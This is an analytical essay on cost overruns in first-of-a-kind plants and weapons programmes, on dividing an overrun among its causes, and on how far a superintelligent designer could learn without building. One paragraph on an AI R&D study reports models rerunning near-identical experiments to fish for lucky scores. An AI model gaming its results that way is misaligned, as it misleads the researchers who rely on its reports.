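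Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost instead of its average cost. For example, if a tunnel has a 70 percent chance of costing 100 and a 30 percent chance of costing 250, its most likely cost is 100 and its average cost is 145. An estimator who reports 100 is honestly giving the most likely cost, but such estimates will be too low on average.

Estimates were much better after the final go-ahead. For the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the average overrun was 4 percent and the median 1 percent, though the standard deviation was 22 percent. The average overrun was 11 percent when measured from the last national plan before the go-ahead. Eliasson adjusted costs with an index of construction prices, which rose by about 39 percent between the 2010 and 2022 plans. General prices rose by only about 16 percent, so correcting for general inflation alone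 would make the increases look larger.

Eliasson thinks the main problem is that governments commit to projects too early. In principle they can drop a project at each stage, but when they revise the national plan they usually drop fewer than a handful, and often none. Early commitment gives project managers little reason to look for a cheaper design, lets landowners and municipalities demand expensive additions in return for their cooperation, and rewards outside promoters who understate costs at the start. Nilsson (2022), in *The Weak Spot of Infrastructure BCA*, found a similar problem in seven large Swedish projects that went ahead despite massive overruns because other public bodies regarded the national plan as a promise.

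Eliasson writes that "we simply do not know" whether optimism bias matters much. He also doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration misrepresents costs, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. He is affiliated with the agency, but his reason is sensible. He revised the study in May 2025, and a journal published it the same year.

The Swedish figures are consistent with the selection argument but don't test it. Early estimates help decide which projects enter the plan and turn out far too low, while late estimates stop almost no projects and turn out nearly right. But late estimates also rest on finished designs and soil surveys, which would make them more accurate even without selection. The study follows projects only once they are in the plan, so it can't show whether the estimates for projects left out were too high.

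The figures are harder to reconcile with a bias that affects every estimate equally, since the estimates made at the go-ahead were only slightly low. The same may not be true of first-of-a-kind plants, because a new chemical process can still fail at start-up, whereas a finished design for an ordinary road leaves few physical facts to discover.

### Foreseeable ignorance

A single unknown fact can surprise anyone, but surprises that keep happening have an average cost. Suppose one in five plants of a new type needs an extra purification unit that costs 100, and nobody can tell in advance which plants will need it. If an estimator adds 20 to every estimate, four plants in five will finish 20 under budget and the fifth will finish 80 over. The estimator is calibrated, meaning that costs match the estimates on average, even though every individual estimate is wrong.

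The RAND equation, which linked underestimation to new technology and impurities, therefore supports both the physical explanation and the cognitive one. The corrosion and the jammed solids were physical problems, and a more honest estimator could not have made the steel last longer. But the link between new technology and low estimates was regular enough for an equation to describe, and the firms had not raised their estimates to allow for it, which supports the cognitive explanation.

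Flyvbjerg and Bester use the same reasoning about a high-speed railway. Its builder's chief executive blamed the overrun on delays, unexpected geology and inflation. They answered that he had assumed a faster schedule than is usual for such lines, had not investigated the ground enough, and had expected prices to vary less than they had in the past. The point about the schedule concerns foreseeable ignorance, since a planner can know that such lines usually take longer without knowing what will delay this one. The point about the ground is different, because the builder could have surveyed the actual conditions instead of relying on an average.

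One reply is that estimators lacked records of past estimates and outcomes, which was largely true before RAND collected them. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that no statistical agency collects these data even for public projects. They and their colleagues spent more than 20 years collecting them, and rejected about a quarter of the cost data as unreliable. A chemical firm that had built two pioneer plants could hardly have worked out how much to add to its next estimate.

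But the reply is a better excuse for the size of the error than for its direction. An estimator with no records might still suspect that a new process will need more equipment than the drawings show, since development work more often adds a unit than removes one. Many firms had also built pioneer plants and knew how they had turned out. And the excuse has been weaker since 1981, because a firm planning a new chemical process could then look up a rough correction in the RAND study, although it couldn't be sure that a formula based on plants from the 1960s and 1970s still applied.

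The excuse is still valid for a technology with no similar predecessors, such as fusion. But competition for funding can also lead estimators to leave out a realistic allowance, and better records alone wouldn't correct that.

### What each account predicts

Each account predicts that approved projects will overrun on average. The accounts make different predictions about projects that researchers seldom see and about what happens when conditions change.

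| Account | Rejected projects, had anyone built them | Stricter approval | Penalties for low estimates | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from unbiased estimates | Finish below estimate on average | Larger overruns | Little change | Smaller overruns as estimates become more precise |
| Optimism bias | Also overrun, though less | Little change from the bias itself | Some improvement if estimators start checking past results | Little change unless estimators use past results |
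| Strategic misrepresentation | Also overrun if their sponsors shaded the figures too | Larger overruns, because sponsors understate more | Smaller overruns | Depends on incentives |
| Physical surprise that nobody could allow for | Overrun about as much if equally new | Little change unless it excludes new technology | Little change | Smaller overruns as builders repeat a technology |

Rejected projects would give the clearest answer, but their costs can't be observed because they were never built. The closest substitute is a software study, Jørgensen's *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (2013), in which professional developers estimated and then completed a set of tasks. According to his slides for *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, 20 developers all did the same five tasks, so he could see the outcomes even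 of high estimates that a client would have rejected. Lower estimates carried a greater risk of overrun. He concluded that selection could explain much of the overrun in software work, but acknowledged that his evidence from real projects had other possible explanations.

The slides also report that software projects done in-house, with no bidding, show no average overrun. We would expect this if selection caused the overruns, but also if misrepresentation did, since an in-house team has no contract to win. Small programming tasks are also very different from building a coal gasifier.

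For infrastructure, the prediction about stricter approval rests on simulation. Jørgensen's slides report a related result from almost 800,000 small software jobs on an outsourcing website. Choosing a bidder 25 percent below the average price, at the same level of skill, raised the probability of failure by 9 percent. That supports the winner's curse, but failure meant a cancelled job or a dissatisfied client, and a deliberately low bid could also have caused either.

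Evidence on penalties is mostly anecdotal. Flyvbjerg and Bester want lawmakers to reward accurate forecasters and punish those whose forecasts are badly wrong, and they describe some prosecutions. Executives at the V.C. Summer nuclear project pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about its cost and completion date. The case doesn't show whether the original estimate was dishonest or whether later estimators became more careful.

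Eliasson cites research showing that overruns on Norwegian projects fell sharply after the government brought in outside reviewers to check early estimates. He also cites Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, for evidence that reference class forecasting reduced overruns in Britain. These results show that some of the error was avoidable, so physical surprises can't explain all of it. They don't separate selection from bias, because reviewers can reduce overruns either by raising all the estimates or by correcting the ones that are accidentally low. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how the reviewers changed the estimates for every candidate project, including the rejected ones.

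Researchers have most often tested whether estimates improve over time. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no improvement in data going back 86 years, and they take this as a sign of persistent bias. But selection would produce the same result if early estimates are no more precise than they used to be, and so would physical surprise if builders keep moving to new technology. A more informative test would follow a single technology from its first plant onwards and include the estimates for plants that nobody built.

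## Can an overrun be divided among its causes?

Owners, auditors and politicians often want to know what percentages of an overrun came from bad estimates, regulation and technical surprises. Reliable percentages might also indicate how much a superintelligent designer could save. The US Department of Defense has made some of the most detailed attempts to calculate them, because federal law requires it to explain its worst overruns.

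### The eight root causes in American law

The US Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1983 limits how far the cost of a major weapon may rise. One of its measures is unit cost, which is a programme's total spending on development and production divided by the number of weapons it buys. If unit cost rises at least 50 percent above the original baseline, or 25 percent above a revised one, the Secretary of Defense must certify the programme again. The *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* added a requirement to analyse the root causes of each such breach, and listed eight to consider. The right-hand column, which isn't part of the Act, matches them with the three families of explanation.

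| Root cause listed in the Act | Closest family |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic performance expectations | Estimates or physical facts |
| Unrealistic baseline estimates for cost or schedule | Estimates |
| Immature technologies, or excessive manufacturing or integration risk | Physical facts |
| Unanticipated design, engineering, manufacturing or integration problems | Physical facts |
| Changes in the quantity bought | Institutions |
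| Inadequate or unstable funding | Institutions |
| Poor performance by government or contractor managers | Institutions |
| Any other matters | Any |

The Act requires an assessment of "the role, if any," of each cause, but not percentages. The causes also overlap. Suppose the air force orders a radar with an untested antenna, budgets as if the antenna will work, and then has to pay for a new one. Immature technology, an unanticipated engineering problem and an unrealistic baseline all explain the same spending. An analyst who wants the figures to add up has to assign that spending to one of the three.

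The Pentagon office in charge of these analyses also sorts cost increases by when they arose. "Inception" increases were inherent in the baseline when officials approved it, while "execution" increases result from later decisions. Some of those decisions respond to a flaw in the baseline, as when managers slow production because each weapon costs more than planned. Others have little or nothing to do with the programme's own problems.

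### Four weapon programmes

McNicol (2012), in *Decisions Made During Program Execution as a Root Cause of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches*, reviewed analyses by RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The table groups his figures for four programmes, in percentage points of growth over the baseline. (The Global Hawk figures cover production only.)

| Programme | Growth in unit cost | Flawed baseline | Later decisions | Not classified |
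|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Minehunting System | 85 | 14 | 65 | 6 |
| Global Hawk drone | 47.1 | 21.5 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| Chemical weapons destruction plants | 41.6 | 21.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| F-35 fighter | 57 | 20 | 8 | 29 |

The Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned craft that searches for sea mines, has the most complete breakdown. A cut in the number ordered accounted for 35 of the 85 points, reliability problems for 22, a poor estimate for 14, and slower production for 8. Some of these figures are well supported. The estimators ignored cost data from two batches the Navy had already bought. The Navy cut its order by just over half because it had chosen a more advanced system for hunting submarines, and the analysts found that reliability played no part in that choice.

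However, a smaller order raises unit cost even when nothing goes wrong. If development costs 1,000 and each craft costs 10 to make, the average cost per craft is 20 for an order of 100 and 30 for an order of 50. The smaller order raises unit cost by half, although it reduces total spending from 2,000 to 1,500. The 35 points therefore give little evidence of whether the programme cost more than it should have.

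The 22 points for reliability are harder to interpret. Early craft broke down too often in tests, but the Navy ordered three batches anyway. It then had to stop production for five years and pay for a reliability programme. The analysts attributed all of this to poor management. But the programme accounted for 18 of the 22 points, and the craft would probably have needed much of that work even if the Navy had waited before ordering. An engineer could reasonably attribute the same money to immature technology.

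The Global Hawk figures depend on a similar choice. About 9.7 points of the growth went to equipment that the Air Force had specified but left out of the 2007 estimate. McNicol counts this as poor management, though he also asks where it belongs. Counting it as an unrealistic estimate would have raised the baseline's share of the growth from 46 to 66 percent. He regards another 13.9 points as signs of success, partly because some of that money went to extra spare parts for aircraft that flew more than planned.

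RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses both studied the F-35's overrun, but in McNicol's view neither clearly explained why the redesign, the largest item, had been necessary. Wrong inflation rates accounted for 14 of the overrun's 57 points, an underestimate of the aircraft's weight for 6, and the redesign for 26, or 31 with the delays it caused. The aircraft had become heavier than planned, and Lockheed Martin was designing three versions with very similar airframes, one of which had to land vertically. The company had worked on the simplest version first, and the government had changed some of the requirements. RAND partly blamed an optimistic baseline, whereas the Institute for Defense Analyses thought that the government's actions had mattered much more than the contractor's performance.

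RAND's own report, *Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* (Blickstein, Boito and colleagues, 2011), summarises the causes of cost growth in the F-35 and three other programmes without using percentages. The researchers, who had 60 days, gave each root cause one tick, or two if they judged it significant. All four programmes got ticks for an underestimated baseline, more expensive components, too little development and testing, inflation, and inadequate or unstable funding. Ticks give a fairer idea than percentages of how much the analysts knew.

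Analysts who studied cost growth at the chemical weapons plants traced it to an unrealistic estimate, the structure of the contracts and a larger allowance for risk, but concluded that the growth "cannot be easily apportioned". These causes were connected. The contracts gave neither the government nor the contractors a reason to control lifetime costs or estimate them realistically, so they could have led to both a low initial estimate and higher spending later. The analysts couldn't work out how much of the growth to blame on the contracts.

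In these four cases, the analysts could quantify the effect of a smaller order or a wrong inflation rate fairly easily. They had far more difficulty with engineering trouble, which matters most in a first-of-a-kind project. Diehl, Gould and Lo's *Root Causes of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches* surveyed fourteen of the Pentagon's analyses from 2010 and 2011. The most common root causes were unrealistic schedules, changing requirements, inadequate government management, and changes in quantity made for outside reasons. Counting how often analysts named each cause doesn't solve the problem, because a cause that appears in every analysis might add very little to the cost each time.

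### Decisions and mistakes

A larger study seems to give a clearer answer. Bolten (2008), in *Sources of weapon system cost growth*, presents RAND's analysis of 35 mature weapon programmes, based on the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress. More than two-thirds of the growth in total cost came from government decisions. Changes in quantity added 22 percent, new requirements 13 percent and schedule changes 9 percent, while errors in estimating costs added 10 percent. (These seem to be percentages of the original estimate, because the three kinds of decision add up to only 44, which is less than two-thirds of 100.)

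*Cost Growth* (Cancian, 2010) reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses attributed only about a third of cost growth to decisions. The institute left out changes in quantity, which can greatly change a programme's total cost. The cost of each F-22 fighter doubled, but the Air Force bought 60 percent fewer of them, so the programme cost less than the original estimate. The Army bought more Stryker vehicles after they did well in Iraq, so total costs rose sharply even though the cost of each vehicle hardly changed.

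Leaving out quantity doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Among the other large items in the RAND study, decisions still account for 22 points out of 32. The two organisations used different methods, and they may also have distinguished decisions from mistakes differently. The distinction is hard to make because many decisions are responses to trouble. If an engine isn't ready and the programme manager delays production by two years, an analyst can record the delay as a schedule change or a technical failure.

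One cost increase can also lead to another. A government that discovers its new fighter will cost twice as much as estimated may order fewer, which raises the unit cost again. In the accounts, this second increase is due to the smaller order, but the government might not have cut the order if the first estimate had been right or the aircraft had been easier to build.

Cancian suggests calling much cost growth "cost discovery", because nobody could have built an aircraft as advanced as the F-22 for the original price. About half of the growth that the institute attributed to decisions paid for some extra capability. So even if the percentage attributed to decisions were correct, it wouldn't show how much money better decisions could have saved.

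### A model of who causes overruns at nuclear plants

In a nuclear project, the firm that causes an extra cost often isn't the one that gets paid for it. Suppose a supplier finds an error in the reactor designer's drawing and sends the drawing back. Because of that error, the owner may have to pay the supplier for idle factory time, the construction crews for waiting, the designer for correcting the drawing, and the lenders for extra months of interest.

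*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Christopher Forsyth and colleagues, 2026) models who causes overruns and who gets paid for them. It compares two reference plants from a US Department of Energy database, each with a 1,144-megawatt pressurised water reactor that enters service in 1987. One represents a small group of unusually cheap projects, with an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and a construction time of 72 months. The other represents the median American project, with an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and a construction time of 98 months. Including interest at 4 percent, the difference in cost is $1.31 billion.

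| Group | Share of the extra cost caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 30.7% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Lenders and investors | 0% | 18.2% |

The $1.31 billion that Forsyth and colleagues call an overrun is the gap in cost between a good project and a typical one. Either plant could have cost more or less than its own estimate.

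In the model, rework accounts for 47.7 percent of the gap and slow work for 30.1 percent. Interest and late deliveries make up the rest. But the researchers inferred the figure for rework rather than taking it from records. They assumed that crews at the median plant were 75 percent as productive as those at the cheap one, based on experience at Vogtle decades later. They also assumed that late deliveries caused any delay that slow work and rework didn't explain. They then calculated how much rework would make up the remaining difference in cost.

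The researchers rated skill on a scale from 0 to 2, giving the designers 1.0 and the subcontractors 1.5, and used these ratings to estimate how much rework each group caused. They attributed the rest of the rework to unfinished designs and blamed all of that on the regulator, because it often ordered design changes in that period. They acknowledge that the designers would in reality be responsible for some of it.

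If the subcontractors' rating falls from 1.5 to 1.0, their share of the total rises from 26.1 to 38.2 percent. The total amount of rework stays the same, and by the model's equations almost all of the offsetting decrease is in the regulator's share, which drops from 22 percent to about 10. The share of the extra cost attributed to the regulator therefore depends on a subcontractor rating that nobody measured.

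The figures for slow work have a better source, a 1980 survey of workers at 11 American nuclear sites. It recorded why the workers lost time, for example because they had no materials or were waiting for an inspection, but not whose fault this was. The researchers estimated that designers and managers could have caused 19 to 82 percent of the lost time, and subcontractors 18 to 70 percent. Forsyth and colleagues took the midpoint of each group's range. The midpoints added up to 114 percent, so they scaled them down to total 100 percent.

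They describe the model as a stylized exercise, meant to show how contracts can punish firms for other people's mistakes. With fixed-price contracts, for example, the subcontractors lose about $61 million in profit because of overruns that others caused. The general conclusion requires only a mismatch between who causes costs and who is paid for them, and some mismatch is almost certain because the regulator isn't paid for overruns and the lenders don't cause them. The individual shares are much less certain, and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence of how much regulators add to the cost of reactors.

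### When one cause changes the effect of another

Better records would narrow the ranges in the nuclear model. But even perfect records can't always assign each cause a unique share of the overrun, because one cause may change how much another adds to the cost.

Suppose replacing a cracked part in a new plant with a stronger one costs 10. Suppose also that the regulator must reapprove the plant after any design change, and that this rule costs 5 in paperwork even if nothing cracks. If the part cracks while the rule is in force, the crew must stop work until the regulator has reviewed the replacement, and the total extra cost is 60.

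| | Without the re-approval rule | With the re-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without cracking | 0 | 5 |
| With cracking | 10 | 60 |

Preventing the crack would reduce the extra cost from 60 to 5, saving 55. Abolishing the rule would reduce it from 60 to 10, saving 50. These savings add up to 105, more than the whole extra cost, because 45 of the 60 arises only when the part both cracks and is subject to the rule, so either remedy would remove it. An engineer could truthfully say that 92 percent of the extra cost would have disappeared without the crack, and a critic of the regulator that 83 percent would have disappeared without the rule.

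The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in a 1974 paper on genes and environment, *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot measure how much of the wall is due to each.

Lewontin also warned against treating a share of the variation as a share of the cause. The 1981 RAND equation accounted for most of the variation in estimating errors between process plants, but its variables didn't necessarily cause the same share of the average error. If every plant in the sample had faced the same re-approval rule, the rule could have added a lot to each plant's cost and still explained none of the differences between them.

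The savings from fixing each cause separately can also add up to less than the total. Suppose the turbine and the operating licence each arrive a year late, and the delay costs the owner 50. Getting only the turbine on time would save nothing, because the plant still could not operate without its licence, and getting only the licence on time would save nothing either. The owner saves the 50 only by fixing both.

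This matters more in some cases than in others. In the nuclear model, rework alone would raise the direct cost of site labour by 33 percent, and slow work alone would raise it by the same amount. Together they raise it by 77 percent, only 11 points more than the sum of their separate effects, so reasonable ways of dividing those 11 points would give fairly similar shares. The interaction is likely to be larger when a fault stops the whole job, as many faults do at start-up.

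It can also be large when analysts measure unit cost. In the example above, halving the order raised the average cost of a craft from 20 to 30. If the Navy also spent 500 on reliability, the average cost would be 25 with the full order and 40 with half of it. The two changes add 10 and 5 separately, but 20 together. The Remote Minehunting System had both a halved order and an expensive reliability programme, so its 35 and 22 points may include a joint cost that the analysts had to allocate.

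### The Shapley split

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several players gain by cooperating, and analysts now use it to divide costs among causes. They add the causes one at a time, note how much each adds to the total, and average each cause's contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | Added by cracking | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking first | 10 | 50 |
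| Re-approval rule first | 55 | 5 |
| Average, or Shapley split | 32.5 | 27.5 |

The Shapley split assigns each cause the cost it would have added alone plus half of the joint 45. The shares always add up to the total, a cause that never adds any cost gets no share, and the order of the causes doesn't affect the result. Forsyth and colleagues used this method to separate the effects of rework, slow work and late deliveries. For the construction crew in the earlier example, whose wages rose while its work slowed, the split gives 15 and 25, almost exactly the same as the result from Eash-Gates and colleagues' logarithms.

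Dividing the joint cost equally is still a convention, because nothing about the plant makes the crack and the rule each responsible for half of the standstill. Forsyth and colleagues instead divided the cost of rework among the groups responsible in proportion to what each would have caused alone. In the cracking example, that method gives 40 to the crack and 20 to the rule.

The Shapley split also depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose the 45 arises only because the regulator is short of staff and takes months over each review. If the analyst lists the staff shortage as a third cause, the crack gets 25, the rule 20 and the shortage 15. The institutional share rises from 27.5 to 35, more than half the total, although nothing about the plant, the regulator or the bill has changed. An analyst who knows regulation well, and so lists many separate regulatory causes, could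 easily give regulation a larger share than a metallurgist would.

A Shapley share also does not predict how much an owner would save by removing a cause. Suppose a test programme that prevents the crack costs 40, and advance approval for replacement parts, which has the same effect as abolishing the rule, also costs 40. Each remedy costs more than its cause's Shapley share, so an owner who relied on the shares would choose neither. But the test programme alone would save 55, a net gain of 15, and advance approval alone would save 50, a net gain of 10. Paying for both would lose 20, because together they cost 80 and save only 60.

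### What removing a cause would save

The savings in this example have definite values once we say what else stays the same. Preventing the crack saves 55 if the rule remains and 10 if the owner has already dealt with the rule. Removing both saves 60.

A superintelligent designer that prevented the crack would therefore save far more than the 10 that the replacement cost, because the owner would also avoid the standstill. It would save much less if the regulator approved changes overnight. If the crack caused a year's delay but the licence was going to be a year late anyway, preventing the crack might save little more than the cost of the repair.

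We also have to specify whether we want to reduce the overrun or the cost. If the F-35's baseline had used the right inflation rates and weight, it would have been higher and the measured growth about 20 points lower, but each aircraft would have cost the same. Avoiding the redesign might have lowered the actual cost, removing up to 31 points of growth. For the Remote Minehunting System, a larger order would have lowered the unit cost but raised the total cost.

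Some of these questions can be answered without knowing who was to blame. In the nuclear model, restoring normal productivity would reduce the increase in site labour costs from 77 percent to 33 percent, whether the designers or the subcontractors were responsible for the slow work. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about productivity, but researchers can check that assumption by measuring how fast crews work. Investigators of a finished project could record how much each possible remedy would have saved, and by when it would have been needed, instead of assigning each cause a share of the overrun.

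Sometimes the evidence for such an estimate is missing. The F-35 might have avoided its redesign if the engineers had allowed more room for extra weight, if the three versions had shared less of their structure, or if Lockheed Martin had started with the version that lands vertically. Each alternative is clear, but two teams of analysts who examined the programme couldn't say how much any of them would have saved.

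## How much could a superintelligent designer learn without building?

In the earlier example of a new plant that cost 180, better knowledge could have saved the builders at most 60. A superintelligent designer might save part of that by calculating a missing fact, finding it in old data, testing for it more cheaply than by building a plant, or choosing a design that doesn't depend on it.

### Arguments about thought and experiment

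The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case that a superintelligence could learn a great deal by thinking about a few observations in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, people in a world full of geniuses decode a message in the changing stars and work out a great deal about the universe it came from. He also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

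The blogger titotal disputes this claim, and a rough calculation shows one difficulty with it. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about one part in a billion. Over a five-metre fall, that is a few millionths of a millimetre, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might consider Einstein's theory as a candidate, but it couldn't determine from footage of the apple which theory was right.

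A designer could list every way an impurity might attack a steel pipe and still not know which will happen in a particular plant, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured. The list is still valuable because it shows which quantities to measure.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. On his blog, The Technium, he argues that no AI could work out how to achieve working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he says that solving problems also takes data, experience and creativity. Kelly is surely right that an AI couldn't do this in a day. But his argument doesn't apply to an AI that spends years running experiments, and it would be odd to assume that a superintelligence would lack creativity.

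Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, and three of his answers concern physical facts. Experiments take time, and each often depends on the result of the one before. Sometimes the data don't exist, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by inventing a quick laboratory test to replace a slow one. An essay in Programmable Mutter likens his vision to Renaissance magic and mentions the objection that progress has bottlenecks besides intelligence, but Amodei had already conceded most of that.

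None of these writers discusses chemical plants or reactors. For those, the disagreement would be about which facts need a new measurement and how long each measurement takes. The five classes of physical unknown differ greatly in both.

### What theory can supply

Some surprises can be predicted from known theory, without testing. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and the parts in any pair might interfere with each other. Human engineers check the pairs that worry them, but a superintelligent designer could check them all. It would presumably notice, for example, if a reactor was too hot for the liquid it was meant to hold.

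Calculations can still be wrong, and materials science is a good field for checking how often. Three public databases each list roughly 100,000 compounds that should be stable according to quantum-mechanical calculations, meaning that no mixture of other substances made from the same elements would have less energy. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc.

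| What formed | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| The predicted compound, in the predicted crystal structure or another ordered one | 8 |
| A solid in which some of the elements had mixed at random | 11 |
| Several different substances | 11 |
| Something the researchers couldn't identify | 4 |

Other scientists had already reported three of the eight. By a strict standard the experiments produced three new compounds.

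The calculations describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, whereas atoms tend to mix in the heat of a furnace. Some of the calculations must also be wrong, because 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database were classified as stable in one and unstable in another. A slower method than arc melting might have produced a few of the missing compounds.

Existing data could have prevented most of the failures. The researchers kept a compound only if one of the databases listed it as stable, a model trained on known compounds rated random mixing as unlikely, and at least one of the predicted structures was stable against its own vibrations. They checked the vibrations with a surrogate model, an AI model that learns from the results of slow calculations to approximate them quickly. Only 11 of the 34 compounds met all three conditions, and all eight successes were among them.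 Testing only those 11 would have raised the success rate from 24 to 73 percent without extra experiments. But the researchers chose the conditions after seeing the results, so the conditions may work less well on new compounds.

A designer could also learn from old papers. The team found the reports of the three known compounds only in a later, more thorough search. A designer that had read everything would have skipped those three tests. A 1974 study also gave the composition, but not the structure, of one of the other five, a compound of yttrium, cobalt and silicon.

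Theory works better for some kinds of chemistry than for others. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that predicted 16 compounds in one well-understood family and made 15 of them. Another team used a similar method on sulfides and selenides and made none of its 15 predicted compounds. A designer therefore has to know how far to trust its theory for a given material, and it learns that mostly from earlier tests.

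A good reply from Yudkowsky's side is that physicists already know the equations that govern these atoms, and the main obstacle is solving them accurately for large numbers of atoms at high temperature. That is partly a problem of mathematics and computing, which a superintelligence might be very good at. If so, it could compute many facts that now take furnace experiments to discover.

### Choosing and running small tests

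Where theory is inadequate, a designer needs tests, and it can save time by choosing them well. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how much this helps. The software typically reached a goal in a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with, but in most studies that method was choosing experiments at random, which competent chemists don't do. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, the software needed ten trials and human experts needed 13 or 14.

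In a more informative comparison, 50 expert chemists and the software each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they knew some chemistry and the software didn't. The software had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. A superintelligent designer would have both the chemists' knowledge and the software's method, so it should do better than either.

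Robots also make each test quicker, but checking what they made can take much longer. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues made seven of 16 predicted compounds in three days (*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, 2025), although Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven were already known. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, first reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Outside researchers re-examined its measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The A-Lab's team later revised the count to 36 out of 57 and explained that "new" meant new to its prediction software. The robots finished their work in 17 days, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), but the correction appeared in 2026, more than two years after the original report.

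Sometimes a measurement can't show whether a prediction was right. In two of their alloys, Di Gianluca and colleagues couldn't tell whether the iron and cobalt atoms were in the predicted order. The two elements look almost the same to X-rays, and the signal that would reveal the order is at most 0.04 percent as strong as the strongest one. A more intelligent analyst couldn't have found the order in these data, because the instrument didn't record that signal. A good designer would realise this beforehand and use neutrons, which distinguish iron from cobalt much better.

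### How well AI models use an experimental budget

The best measurements of experimental judgment come from AI research, where an experiment means training a model on a computer. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one graphics processor for each. The models only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched that standard with 2.3 times less computing time (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

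Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who already knows the result can skip the experiment. They compared the models with the simplest guess, that each score would equal the previous one. Even the best possible prediction would have some error, because the scores vary randomly. The best models closed about half the gap between the simplest guess's error and that minimum.

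Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a much worse result. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked for a new way to train a language model. It compared their results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both spent part of that time rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, which probably knew the human method from their training data, came closer but didn't match it.

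The two studies are compatible because they set different kinds of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems had quick, reliable scoring, and models could do well by tuning and combining known methods. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component. When they hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though with so few problems this could be chance. Epoch AI's task required an invention. Designing a new kind of plant resembles that task in some ways, because the designers need new ideas and get slow, noisy results.

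The Epoch AI study provides little evidence about a superintelligent designer because it tested only two models from 2026 on one problem. They did badly because they misused their experiments, which a superintelligent designer by definition wouldn't do. The study doesn't show that 3,000 hours were too few to find the answer. The standard was also high, since the researchers compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and many human projects fail. The task also didn't involve metal, chemicals or waiting for anything to corrode.

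### Full scale and integration

A designer could study some full-scale problems in a laboratory. In the earlier example of a plant that recycles unreacted material, an impurity built up to 50 times the amount that forms in a single pass. A designer who has calculated this buildup can add that much of the impurity to a flask with a piece of steel and see how it affects the metal. The test works only for impurities that somebody has detected, and it doesn't reproduce the welds, flow and temperature changes of a real pipe.

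Testing for other problems requires full-sized equipment but not a whole plant. If a powder might jam in a hopper, the owner can build one hopper and fill it. A superintelligent designer could work out which two or three pieces are worth building early.

Separate tests can't show everything that will happen when the pieces run together. Suppose a filter and a pump each pass their tests, but the pump's vibration packs powder in the filter so tightly that the filter clogs. A designer with a complete model of the plant might predict this, but the model would need to include how that powder packs when shaken. If nobody has thought to measure that, the model will probably use a wrong number.

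In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge needed for real-world work comes only from doing it, and that safety limits how fast anyone can gather it. They cite self-driving car firms, which had to put a few cars on the road, learn from mistakes and then add more. A 2026 post on their website, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says that AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much research isn't of this kind.

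Plants look harder than cars because a thousand cars can gather experience at once, whereas the owner of a first plant has only one. But they also look easier in one way, because a plant is a closed system that its designer can fill with sensors, while streets are full of strangers who behave unpredictably.

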